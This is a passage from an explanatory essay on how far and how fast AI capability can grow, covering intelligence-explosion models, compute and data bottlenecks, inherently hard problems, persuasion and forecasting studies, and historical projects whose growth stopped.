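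|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 5,400 |
| 1 | the same | 40 |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 9 |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.4 |

Forty doublings multiply to about a trillion, or 12 orders of magnitude. If progress starts at threefold a year, the first doubling takes 7.6 months. All forty would then take less than six years if *r* were 1.2 and about 3,400 years if it were 0.8. Large numbers of AI researchers would probably start at a faster pace than today's, which would shorten both times by the same proportion.

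When *r* is above 1, the equation reaches infinity in a finite time. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 9.2 times the length of the first.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give the general rule. If capability *I* increases by at least *aI*^*p* per unit of time and *p* is greater than 1, it becomes infinite no later than

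*T* = *I*(0)^(1 − *p*) / (*a*(*p* − 1))

where *I*(0) is its starting value. If *p* is 1 or less and *a* stays bounded, capability can still grow forever but never reaches infinity at a finite date. In Eth and Davidson's model *p* is 2 − 1/*r*, which passes 1 exactly when *r* does.

No finite machine could follow this curve to the end. A memory of *n* bits can hold at most 2^*n* different programs, and at least one of them must be the best, or tied for best, at a given task. Once the machine runs that program, its software for that task can't improve. A computer also can't adopt improvements faster than its signals travel. With the 7.6-month start and an *r* of 1.2, the fortieth doubling would take about two and a half days and the hundredth less than four minutes. Researchers would have to invent, train and test a new method in that time. So *r* must fall as software approaches its limit,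 and an *r* above 1 today would mean a period of accelerating growth, perhaps very dramatic, followed by a slowdown.

### How much room software has

Forethought estimated that better software could increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. It reached this figure by comparing AI training with human learning:

1. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP.
2. GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train, if the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 was as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
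3. If GPT-6's computations were as useful as a person's, its training would be 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning.
4. Learning could become another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain's, which gives a total of 9 to 15.

The second step looks too high for the models whose compute has been estimated. Epoch AI's largest published estimate, 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, is only 500 times the human figure, a gap of 2.7 orders of magnitude. That gap makes the total 6.7 to 12.7 and lowers the middle of the range from 12 to 9.7. A newer model may have used more. If one had used all the compute that the Colossus 2 site could supply in nine months, 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, the gap would be 4.1 orders of magnitude.

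The human figure is also rough. It corresponds to a brain performing about 10^15 FLOP per second for 30 years, and nobody can count a brain's operations directly. The third step is even harder to check. If one of Grok 4's computations is only a tenth as useful as a person's, the gap becomes ten times larger.

The fourth step contributes most of the total and has the weakest support. Forethought argues for it by noting that people spend little of their lives on concentrated study, that their learning material could be much better, and that evolution had to fit the brain into a body. These points make further gains likely, but don't show how large they are. The range comes from Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In a comment on the paper, one of the two explained that he had interviewed people and asked them to guess the size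 of each possible improvement. He called the resulting limits "especially speculative" and agreed that his simulation should have given them a wider range.

A lower ceiling would barely shorten an intelligence explosion. An improvement of 9.7 orders of magnitude is about 32 doublings. If *r* stayed at 1.2, all 32 together would take 8.9 times as long as the first doubling, and 40 would take 9.1 times as long, because the last few doublings are very quick. But the final software would be about 200 times less efficient than in Forethought's estimate.

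Forethought's combined ceiling for software, chips and energy is about 23 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth and 32 with the Sun's whole output. The software ceiling is the least certain of the three because nobody knows what the best possible learning algorithm looks like, whereas physicists can measure the Sun's output.

### Experiments and other bottlenecks

With *r*, Eth and Davidson treat AI research as if it needed only more or better thinking, but researchers also need compute to run experiments. Epoch AI estimated that 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of released models, and the other 90% to experiments. Researchers have found similar proportions at Chinese companies.

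The effect of this depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. One common formula for research effort *R* uses thinking *L* and experimental compute *E*:

*R* = (½*L*^*q* + ½*E*^*q*)^(1/*q*), where *q* = 1 − 1/*σ*

Suppose AI multiplies the amount of thinking by a million while the number of chips stays the same. Research effort then rises about 250,000-fold if *σ* is 2, and the increase approaches 1,000-fold as *σ* approaches 1. If *σ* is 0.5, effort only doubles, because the researchers spend nearly all their time waiting for results.

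Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure *σ* in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek adjusted their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. Their basic model suggested that thinking can easily replace compute. A second version, which assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, suggested that the two are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both researchers, call the findings inconclusive.

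Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more sceptical of an explosion driven by software alone. They have argued that compute and research labour are complements, and that past progress is a poor guide to what labour could do by itself because compute was growing too. One reply is that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, and a better researcher may need fewer experiments. This reply is weaker if small experiments are not enough, and Gundlach's results suggest that some of the most valuable methods show their full advantage only in large runs.

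Ho and Whitfill argue in an essay for Epoch AI that the debate needs its own experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams inside a laboratory randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

AI may also improve some parts of training much more than others. Suppose training needs two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them by a factor of a million. The total falls only by about half, because the other stage still uses as much as before. Some parts also have little room to improve. If the basic programs that run on a chip already use 50% of its capacity, research can at most double their speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such differences to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until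 the unimproved part uses most of the compute.

Data could be another bottleneck. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, through better filtering of text and more examples made for training. Filtering may be a one-time gain, since a developer can remove the bad text only once. But AI might help make new examples and practice problems, which would ease this bottleneck.

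Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* gives a more general reason for doubt. It predicts that AI will become central to its own development, but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential because adding agents to a problem brings more repetition and waste. This is plausible for agents that learned from similar data and tend to have similar ideas. But it is a prediction about how inefficient self-improvement will be, and it has to be tested against what laboratories get from their agents.

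### What the laboratories measure

Companies that build AI have published several measures of how much it helps them, mostly of activity rather than progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) states that AI could one day design and develop its own successor, but that this hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable. Cunningham and colleagues collect some of its figures along with others:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
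- Anthropic staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive.
- Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gain at 1.4- to 2-fold.
- In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time. Claude models from 2025 had managed 50%.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

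The code figure probably overstates progress the most, because a programmer with an AI assistant can produce more lines without producing more useful software. People's estimates of their own productivity are unreliable too. A 2025 METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers believed the tools had sped them up. OpenAI's figure measures how much compute the agents use, which shows that the company finds them worth running but doesn't show how much they discover.

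The research decisions are more relevant because AI would have to take over choosing what to try next, among other jobs. Results on whole tasks are mixed. According to the companies' own reports on their models, AI generally beats people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better, but often fails at difficult debugging.

Anthropic also keeps an automation index, which tracks how much of its research and development AI does. The company has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. METR estimated a roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true figure could be smaller. Progress has clearly risen much less than the amount of code, as one would expect if experiments, data or human judgement were limiting it.

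### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration". Fully automating research is not enough to cause it, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

They break the feedback loop into three steps and multiply their strengths:

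loop strength = *r* × *u* × *v*

Here *u* is the proportional rise in research effort when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third factor, *v*, converts better algorithms into points on the index. Progress accelerates if the product is above 1.

For *r*, they divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1. For *v*, they use the relation between training compute and index scores, which gives 6.5, or about 15 points for every tenfold gain in compute. They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equal gain in compute would. The loop then sustains itself if *u* is above 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must make research about 15% more productive.

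The only available estimate of *u* is very rough. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's staff were four times as productive by 2026, each point added about 9% to their productivity. The loop strength would then be about 0.56, a little over half the strength needed.

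The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates, assuming research effort triples each year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | *r* | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.2 |

If progress is tenfold a year and research effort grows threefold, the loop would already sustain itself. But effort has probably grown faster than that recently, as companies have added both chips and coding agents. With fivefold growth in effort, *r* would be about 1.4 and the loop strength 0.8. A loop strength above 1 should also have made Epoch AI's index accelerate. Its steady rise since September 2024 is evidence against that.

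The fourfold gain in productivity is probably an overestimate, and if so, the loop is even weaker. But 9% is an average over the whole period. Cunningham and colleagues think each point is now worth more than in early 2025, because a model that can finish a research task is far more useful than one that can only complete a line of code. Their best guess is that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

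In a research note for METR (2026), two of the researchers who wrote the paper call the calculation very loose and a first draft. They don't consider the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Revenue could also strengthen the loop, since better AI brings in money for more chips. But this part of the loop is slower, because building factories and power stations takes longer than changing software. An acceleration might also be confined mostly to work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics.

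Forecasts vary widely. In a METR survey in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists an update published that November by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with a title that predicts an intelligence explosion in 2027. These forecasts are of different events. An AI could build its successor without the rate of progress tripling, for instance if each new model took as long to make as the last.

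People who would see such an acceleration first are also paying attention to the possibility. Chan, Winter and colleagues published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* in September 2026. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the academic researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Davidson and Eth. Staff at competing companies take the question seriously enough to write about it together, though this isn't evidence about the value of *r*.

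## Problems that more intelligence does not solve faster

AI capability could level off on some tasks even if compute kept growing and AI sped up AI research. A task may need more steps than any computer can perform. Another may depend on details too small to measure, or on an experiment that takes years. In some human affairs, trained people may already do about as well as anyone can.

### Too many possibilities

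In the travelling salesman problem, a traveller has to visit every city on a list and return home by the shortest route. With ten cities there are 181,440 possible routes, and with twenty there are about 6 × 10^16. A method from 1962 avoids checking every route but still takes about *n*² × 2^*n* steps for *n* cities, so each extra city roughly doubles the work. If one step took one FLOP and memory were unlimited, the compute used to train GPT-4 would be enough to solve the problem for 71 cities. Ten thousand times as much compute, roughly the largest training run likely to be feasible by 2030, would be enough for 84.

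The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems quickly, from timetabling to checking circuit designs. A method is fast here if its number of steps grows no faster than a power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, this is a hard limit for both people and machines.

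The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that we can infer little from this limit about what AI can achieve. The theory mostly covers exact answers in the worst possible case. Real maps have structure that lets a program rule out most routes, and researchers have found the exact shortest route for a case with 85,900 cities. By 2007 they also had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, a difference that a delivery company would seldom notice. They know this without having the shortest route because they can calculate a length that no route can beat.

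In older blog posts, Ramez Naam used protein folding as an example of a problem that can become exponentially harder with size. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It learned from structures that biologists had already measured, so it didn't have to search through every possible shape.

An approximate answer is useless for some problems. A nearly correct key doesn't open an encrypted file, and a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", a hypothetical one-kilogram computer running at the limits of physics, would need about 7 × 10^18 years to try them all at one key per operation. (A quantum search would take far fewer steps, but no existing machine could run one this large.) But Gwern points out that spies seldom try every key. They steal the key, plant a fault in the hardware or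 find a mistake in the software, and a capable AI could do the same.

Naam also argued that designing a better mind is probably hard in this way. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence of the mind being designed, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only 1.41 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. Gwern replied that the AI could copy itself, so its successor need not be worse, and that it could also use more compute.

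Naam's assumption that difficulty grows with the square of intelligence corresponds to an *r* of one half in Eth and Davidson's model of AI research. Software then improves linearly, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. This rules out an explosion driven by software alone, but it doesn't set a ceiling on capability.

### Chess

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, has argued that some mathematical problems will always challenge computers, so people who can work on them need not fear for their jobs. Gwern replies that chess and Go are hard in the same sense, yet machines already play both far better than people.

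Chess has roughly 5 × 10^44 legal positions. If a 100-megawatt data centre of NVIDIA's Rubin chips could examine one position per FLOP, it would need about 10^16 years to examine them all. Chess programs instead examine a tiny fraction of the positions and estimate which are good.

These estimates are imperfect but much better than a person's. The best human rating ever is about 2,882, held by Magnus Carlsen, and the program Komodo had a rating of 3,358 in 2016. Chess ratings turn a difference in strength into an expected score:

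1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)) = 0.94

A draw counts as half a point, so 0.94 is an average score and not quite the probability of winning a game. If it were, Gwern calculates that Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game matches, so a moderate advantage in each game can make winning a match nearly certain.

Chess also has a maximum, which is perfect play. Nobody knows how far today's programs are from it, but when the best ones play each other from the normal starting position, most games end in draws. Tournament organisers therefore start many games from unbalanced positions to give one side a real chance to win. Further improvement may still matter in difficult positions, but no program can beat an opponent who makes no losing mistake, however much compute it uses.

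### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast starts at *e* and doubles every *d* days, it reaches *e* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* days. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some size *L*, which happens after

*T* = *d* × log₂(*L*/*e*)

days. If errors double every 1.5 days, measuring the starting weather ten times as accurately adds 1.5 × 3.32, or about 5 days. A hundred times the accuracy adds 10 days, and a million times adds only 30.

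The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, double much faster than errors in large storms, and then spread to the larger scales. Each improvement in detail therefore extends the forecast by less than the last. In a standard theory of turbulence, halving the size of the smallest eddy in the forecast adds 63% as much time as the previous halving, so infinitely many halvings would together add only 2.7 times as much as the first.

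Weather forecasts may have a hard limit. In 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated it by running detailed simulations from almost identical starting conditions. They put the limit for day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes at about two weeks. Good forecasts at the time reached about ten days, and cutting the error in the starting data tenfold would extend them by up to five days.

AI has brought forecasts closer to this limit while using very little computing power. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. It was more accurate than the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' main forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. A year later, the company's GenCast outperformed the centre's probability forecasts on 97.2% of 1,320 measures, at ranges of up to 15 days.

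One experiment suggests two weeks may be too low a limit for weather forecasts. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions given to GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. Real forecasters can't do this, because they don't know the later weather. The result may also reflect how GraphCast behaves more than how the atmosphere does. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that another AI weather model did not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors.

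Some unstable systems can be controlled instead of predicted. Gwern quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Some fighter aircraft, for example, would tumble without constant corrections from a computer. Such control requires frequent measurements and a way to counteract changes, which we don't have for a continent's weather.

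### Waiting on the world

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, listed what limits the returns to intelligence in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*:

- Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, and an experiment often has to wait for the one before.
- Some questions need data that nobody has. Particle physicists, for example, depend on what their accelerators can produce.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much better than people already do.
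- Laws, habits and people's wishes restrict what an AI can do.
- Nobody can break the laws of physics.

A trial that tests whether a drug helps patients survive for five years takes at least five years, however fast the researchers think. Better drugs could shorten some trials, as Amodei argued. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so testing a drug that works twice as well takes a quarter as many. Researchers can also run trials side by side, or measure an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. None of these methods reveals a side effect that appears only after ten years.

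Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that almost nobody has worked out how hard it is to build the technologies that some forecasters expect superhuman AI to develop quickly. It quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a large population of superhuman AIs to develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. The essay accepts that AI might soon far surpass human experts, but technologies that take intelligence to make can still differ greatly in how much work they require, as an axe and a nuclear weapon do.

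Epoch AI proposes that researchers choose one technology, define it exactly, and estimate how long AIs would take to build it, given explicit assumptions about their number, speed and tools. It found only one public example, Damon Binder's study of energy production. Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks.

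Studies like this have sometimes worked. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before any rocket reached space. But Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples. Tsiolkovsky's case also shows how long the rest of the work can take. Engineers still had to build the pumps, engines and guidance systems, and learn from rockets that exploded.

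### Weak links

The bottleneck that appears when AI improves only one stage of training can appear in any project. Suppose AI can help with a share *s* of the original work and does that share *k* times as fast. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast | No time at all |
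|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Amodei guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That is a tenfold speedup, the most possible if a tenth of the work can't go any faster. More intelligence would then help further only by shrinking that tenth, for example by replacing an experiment with a simulation. AlphaFold replaced experiments for many protein structures, but only after biologists had spent decades measuring the structures it was trained on.

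Economists apply the same idea to whole economies, whose output may depend most on the necessary tasks that improve slowest. In one common model, the formula above also gives total output, with *s* as an activity's share of the economy. If AI made unlimited amounts of something that accounts for 2% of the economy, total output would rise by only about 2%.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a fuller model of this kind, in which machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas, and fitted it to American economic history. Growth accelerates so slowly that output is only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. The forecast's weakness is that it bases the pace of automation on the past. If AI and robots took over the slow tasks much sooner than earlier machines did, those tasks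 would limit growth less, though physical delays would remain.

### Persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that some human affairs also leave little room for improvement. They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they expect AI to far outperform people in relatively few real-world mental tasks, because the main human weakness is slowness and most tasks don't demand great speed. In many other tasks, they think trained people are already close to the limit and chance causes most of the remaining error.

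"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI and people persuade others, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in these participants' opinions with that of participants who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

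| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Four of the 56 debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the topics themselves, researchers paid them to prepare, and the best persuader won £1,000. During coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Even so, the highest estimated effect for any individual debater was 9.9 points, compared with the AI's average of 13.9.

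Speed explains most of the AI's lead over the coached debaters. The AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead disappeared. This result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that slowness is the main human weakness, but conflicts with their view that speed seldom matters.

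The slower AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The relation is roughly logarithmic. Tripling the claims from 12 to 37 was associated with a gain of about 4 points, so another 4 points would take over 100 claims if the same trend held. People can read only a limited amount in 14 minutes, so this advantage probably can't grow much further.

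The effects also faded. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect among people who returned had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The experiment measured behaviour and not just opinion, but it barely tested the prediction about self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test in which people gave up £20, because people often donate to charity willingly. The result doesn't contradict their prediction as worded, but trained people clearly have not reached the limit of persuasion by text.

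### Forecasting

Some error in forecasting is unavoidable. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event really has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 60% scores 0.22. The best possible forecaster therefore scores only slightly better than a good one, and telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take over 300 independent questions like this.

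Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of the best AI forecasters with a team of professional human forecasters. A negative score means the humans did better. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of earlier results, also includes the scores for 2024.

| Period | Bot team's score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
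| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January to April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The latest comparison used 99 questions and ended close to a tie. As individuals, though, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

AI did even better at forecasting later in the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, found no statistically significant difference between several AI systems and superforecasters. In September, AI took first, second and fifth place in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, against hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

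Both results have weaknesses. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how superforecasters would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute acknowledges the problem and plans to collect new human forecasts. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company calls the tournament results "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

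AI has roughly caught up with the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, but it has not clearly passed them. We would see this result if AI had reached a ceiling near human level, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose, but also if it were still improving and on its way past human level. The next few tournaments will therefore be more informative than the last few.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, nearly all of them AI systems, and found that none had reliably beaten the market prices they received with the questions. The superforecasters had not done so either. This is consistent with a ceiling on forecasting accuracy close to current levels, since prediction markets may already use most of the available information.

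But a forecaster who finds new information can lower the limit on error. Telling the Future describes an AI system that worked out an answer by reading election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board. Hindustan Times reports that an AI developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This shows that someone can beat market prices by a wide margin, though among many thousands of bettors a few will also do so by luck.

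AI also has room to improve on conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the economy. Governments often need this kind of forecast most. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the AI systems of about a year earlier did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts still believed top superforecasters were ahead.

### Whether intelligence has a maximum

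Chess skill is limited by perfect play, and a forecast can't be better than the true probabilities. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asks whether intelligence as a whole also has a maximum. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He and Shane Legg turned this definition into a score that always lies between 0 and 1 by averaging an agent's success over every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more.

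On this definition, intelligence has an upper bound. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score, because it considers every computable explanation of what it has seen and picks the action with the best expected result. No real computer can run AIXI, since it would need infinite computing power. Real machines could keep getting closer to its score but never reach it.

Even when a task has a maximum score, how much machines can still improve depends on the scale used. If a program improves from 0.9 to 0.99, its score rises by a tenth. Hutter notes that a different measure, 1 / (1 − score), would rise from 10 to 100 and grow without limit as the score approached 1. He finds the original scale more sensible for chess. For long tasks the second measure can be more useful, because a model that makes mistakes less often can complete longer tasks.

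Hutter also didn't know where people stand on his scale. If they are already near the top, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people but still comprehensible to them. He doubted that people are near the top, but could not rule it out. Dogs are more intelligent than worms and people are more intelligent than dogs, and he saw no good argument that the sequence stops with people.

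## How earlier grand projects stopped growing

Most of the big projects that people compare with AI stopped growing well before they reached a hard limit, because they met their goal, cost too much or lost political support. Eight famous examples illustrate how growth can end early, but they are not enough to estimate how often it does.

| Project | What grew | Peak | What ended the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
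| Egyptian pyramids | Height, from 62 to 147 m in about a century | about 2560 BC | Later kings built smaller ones |
| Gothic cathedrals | Vault height, from 33 to 48 m in about a century | 1272 | A collapse, then war and lack of money |
| British railways | Route length, threefold from 1843 to 1850 | 1847 (spending) | Investors lost money |
| Manhattan Project | Workforce, from almost none to about 129,000 in two years | 1944 | It built the bomb |
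| Apollo | NASA's spending, eightfold from 1961 to 1966 | 1966 | Budget cuts, then success |
| Supersonic flight | Airliner speed, from 900 to 2,150 km/h | 1976 to 2003 | Fuel costs, noise and few customers |
| Particle accelerators | Beam energy, about a millionfold from 1932 to the late 1980s | still rising, slowly | Cost, and a vote in Congress |
| Moore's law | Transistors per chip, twofold every two years | still rising, more slowly | Rising cost of research and factories |

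### Goals that people reached or dropped

The largest Egyptian pyramids came early. Djoser's step pyramid, from around 2650 BC, was 62 m high, and Khufu's Great Pyramid reached 147 m about a century later. By the measurements in Mark Lehner's *The Complete Pyramids* (1997), the Great Pyramid contains about 2.6 million cubic metres of stone, eleven times as much as the pyramid of Khufu's grandson Menkaure. After Khufu's son Khafre, no king finished a pyramid more than 80 m high, although Egyptians kept building pyramids for another thousand years.

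No surviving text explains why later Egyptian kings built smaller pyramids, but Egyptologists point to the cost and to a shift of effort into temples. The stone was strong enough for taller pyramids. A column of limestone 147 m high puts a pressure of about 3.6 megapascals on its base, and limestone can usually bear at least ten times that. The amount of stone was a bigger problem, because a pyramid twice as high with the same slope needs eight times as much.

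The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, reached its goal in July 1945, but bombs kept getting more powerful. The first test released as much energy as about 25,000 tonnes of TNT. In October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb equal to 50 million tonnes, about two thousand times as much, and its designers had halved its power for the test.

Hydrogen bombs are probably the closest thing in history to a technology with no natural limit. They have no known maximum size, because each stage can set off a larger one. Yet the largest bomb ever tested was set off in 1961. Armed forces had no target that needed a bigger one, more accurate missiles made smaller warheads more useful, and a 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere.

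NASA's budget started to shrink before Apollo reached the Moon. Its share of US federal spending rose from 0.9% in 1961 to 4.4% in 1966, then fell below 1% by 1975. In 1968, a year before the first landing, the agency decided to stop building Saturn V Moon rockets. The war in Vietnam and new social programmes competed for the money. After the landing, President Nixon chose not to set another goal of the same size, as John Logsdon describes in *After Apollo?* (2015). The physical limit on speed played no part in the decision, since the Apollo 10 crew had travelled at about 11 km per second, less than 0.004% of the speed of light.

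### Growth that cost too much

The economic historian B. R. Mitchell estimates that British investors put about £44 million into building railways in 1847. Route length in Great Britain grew from about 3,200 km in 1843 to nearly 10,000 km in 1850. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and companies never built roughly a third of the lines Parliament had authorised. Andrew Odlyzko argues in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010) that investors ignored clear evidence that traffic would not grow enough to pay for all these lines.

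But the crash only slowed the network's growth. By 1914 it was about 32,000 km long, more than three times its length in 1850. It stopped growing once most sizeable towns had a station, and later shrank as people and goods moved to the roads.

Passenger aircraft got faster for four decades. The Douglas DC-3 of the 1930s cruised at about 330 km/h, the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 900, and Concorde, which entered service in 1976, at about 2,150. Today's new airliners fly at about the speed of the 707.

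Supersonic flight is possible but expensive, partly because air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound. Concorde produced about 7 newtons of lift for each newton of drag at its cruising speed, while a Boeing 747 produced about 17, so Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger. Its sonic boom also limited where it could fly, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Congress had already stopped funding an American rival in 1971. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the airlines retired them in 2003.

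Particle accelerators got larger as well as more powerful. In a ring that bends protons with magnets, the beam energy is

*E* ≈ 0.3 × *B* × *R*

where *E* is in tera-electronvolts (TeV), *B* is the magnetic field in tesla, and *R* is the radius of the bends in kilometres. With the same magnets, doubling the energy means doubling the ring. The American Superconducting Super Collider was to reach 20 TeV with 6.6-tesla magnets, which required a radius of about 10 km and a ring 87 km around.

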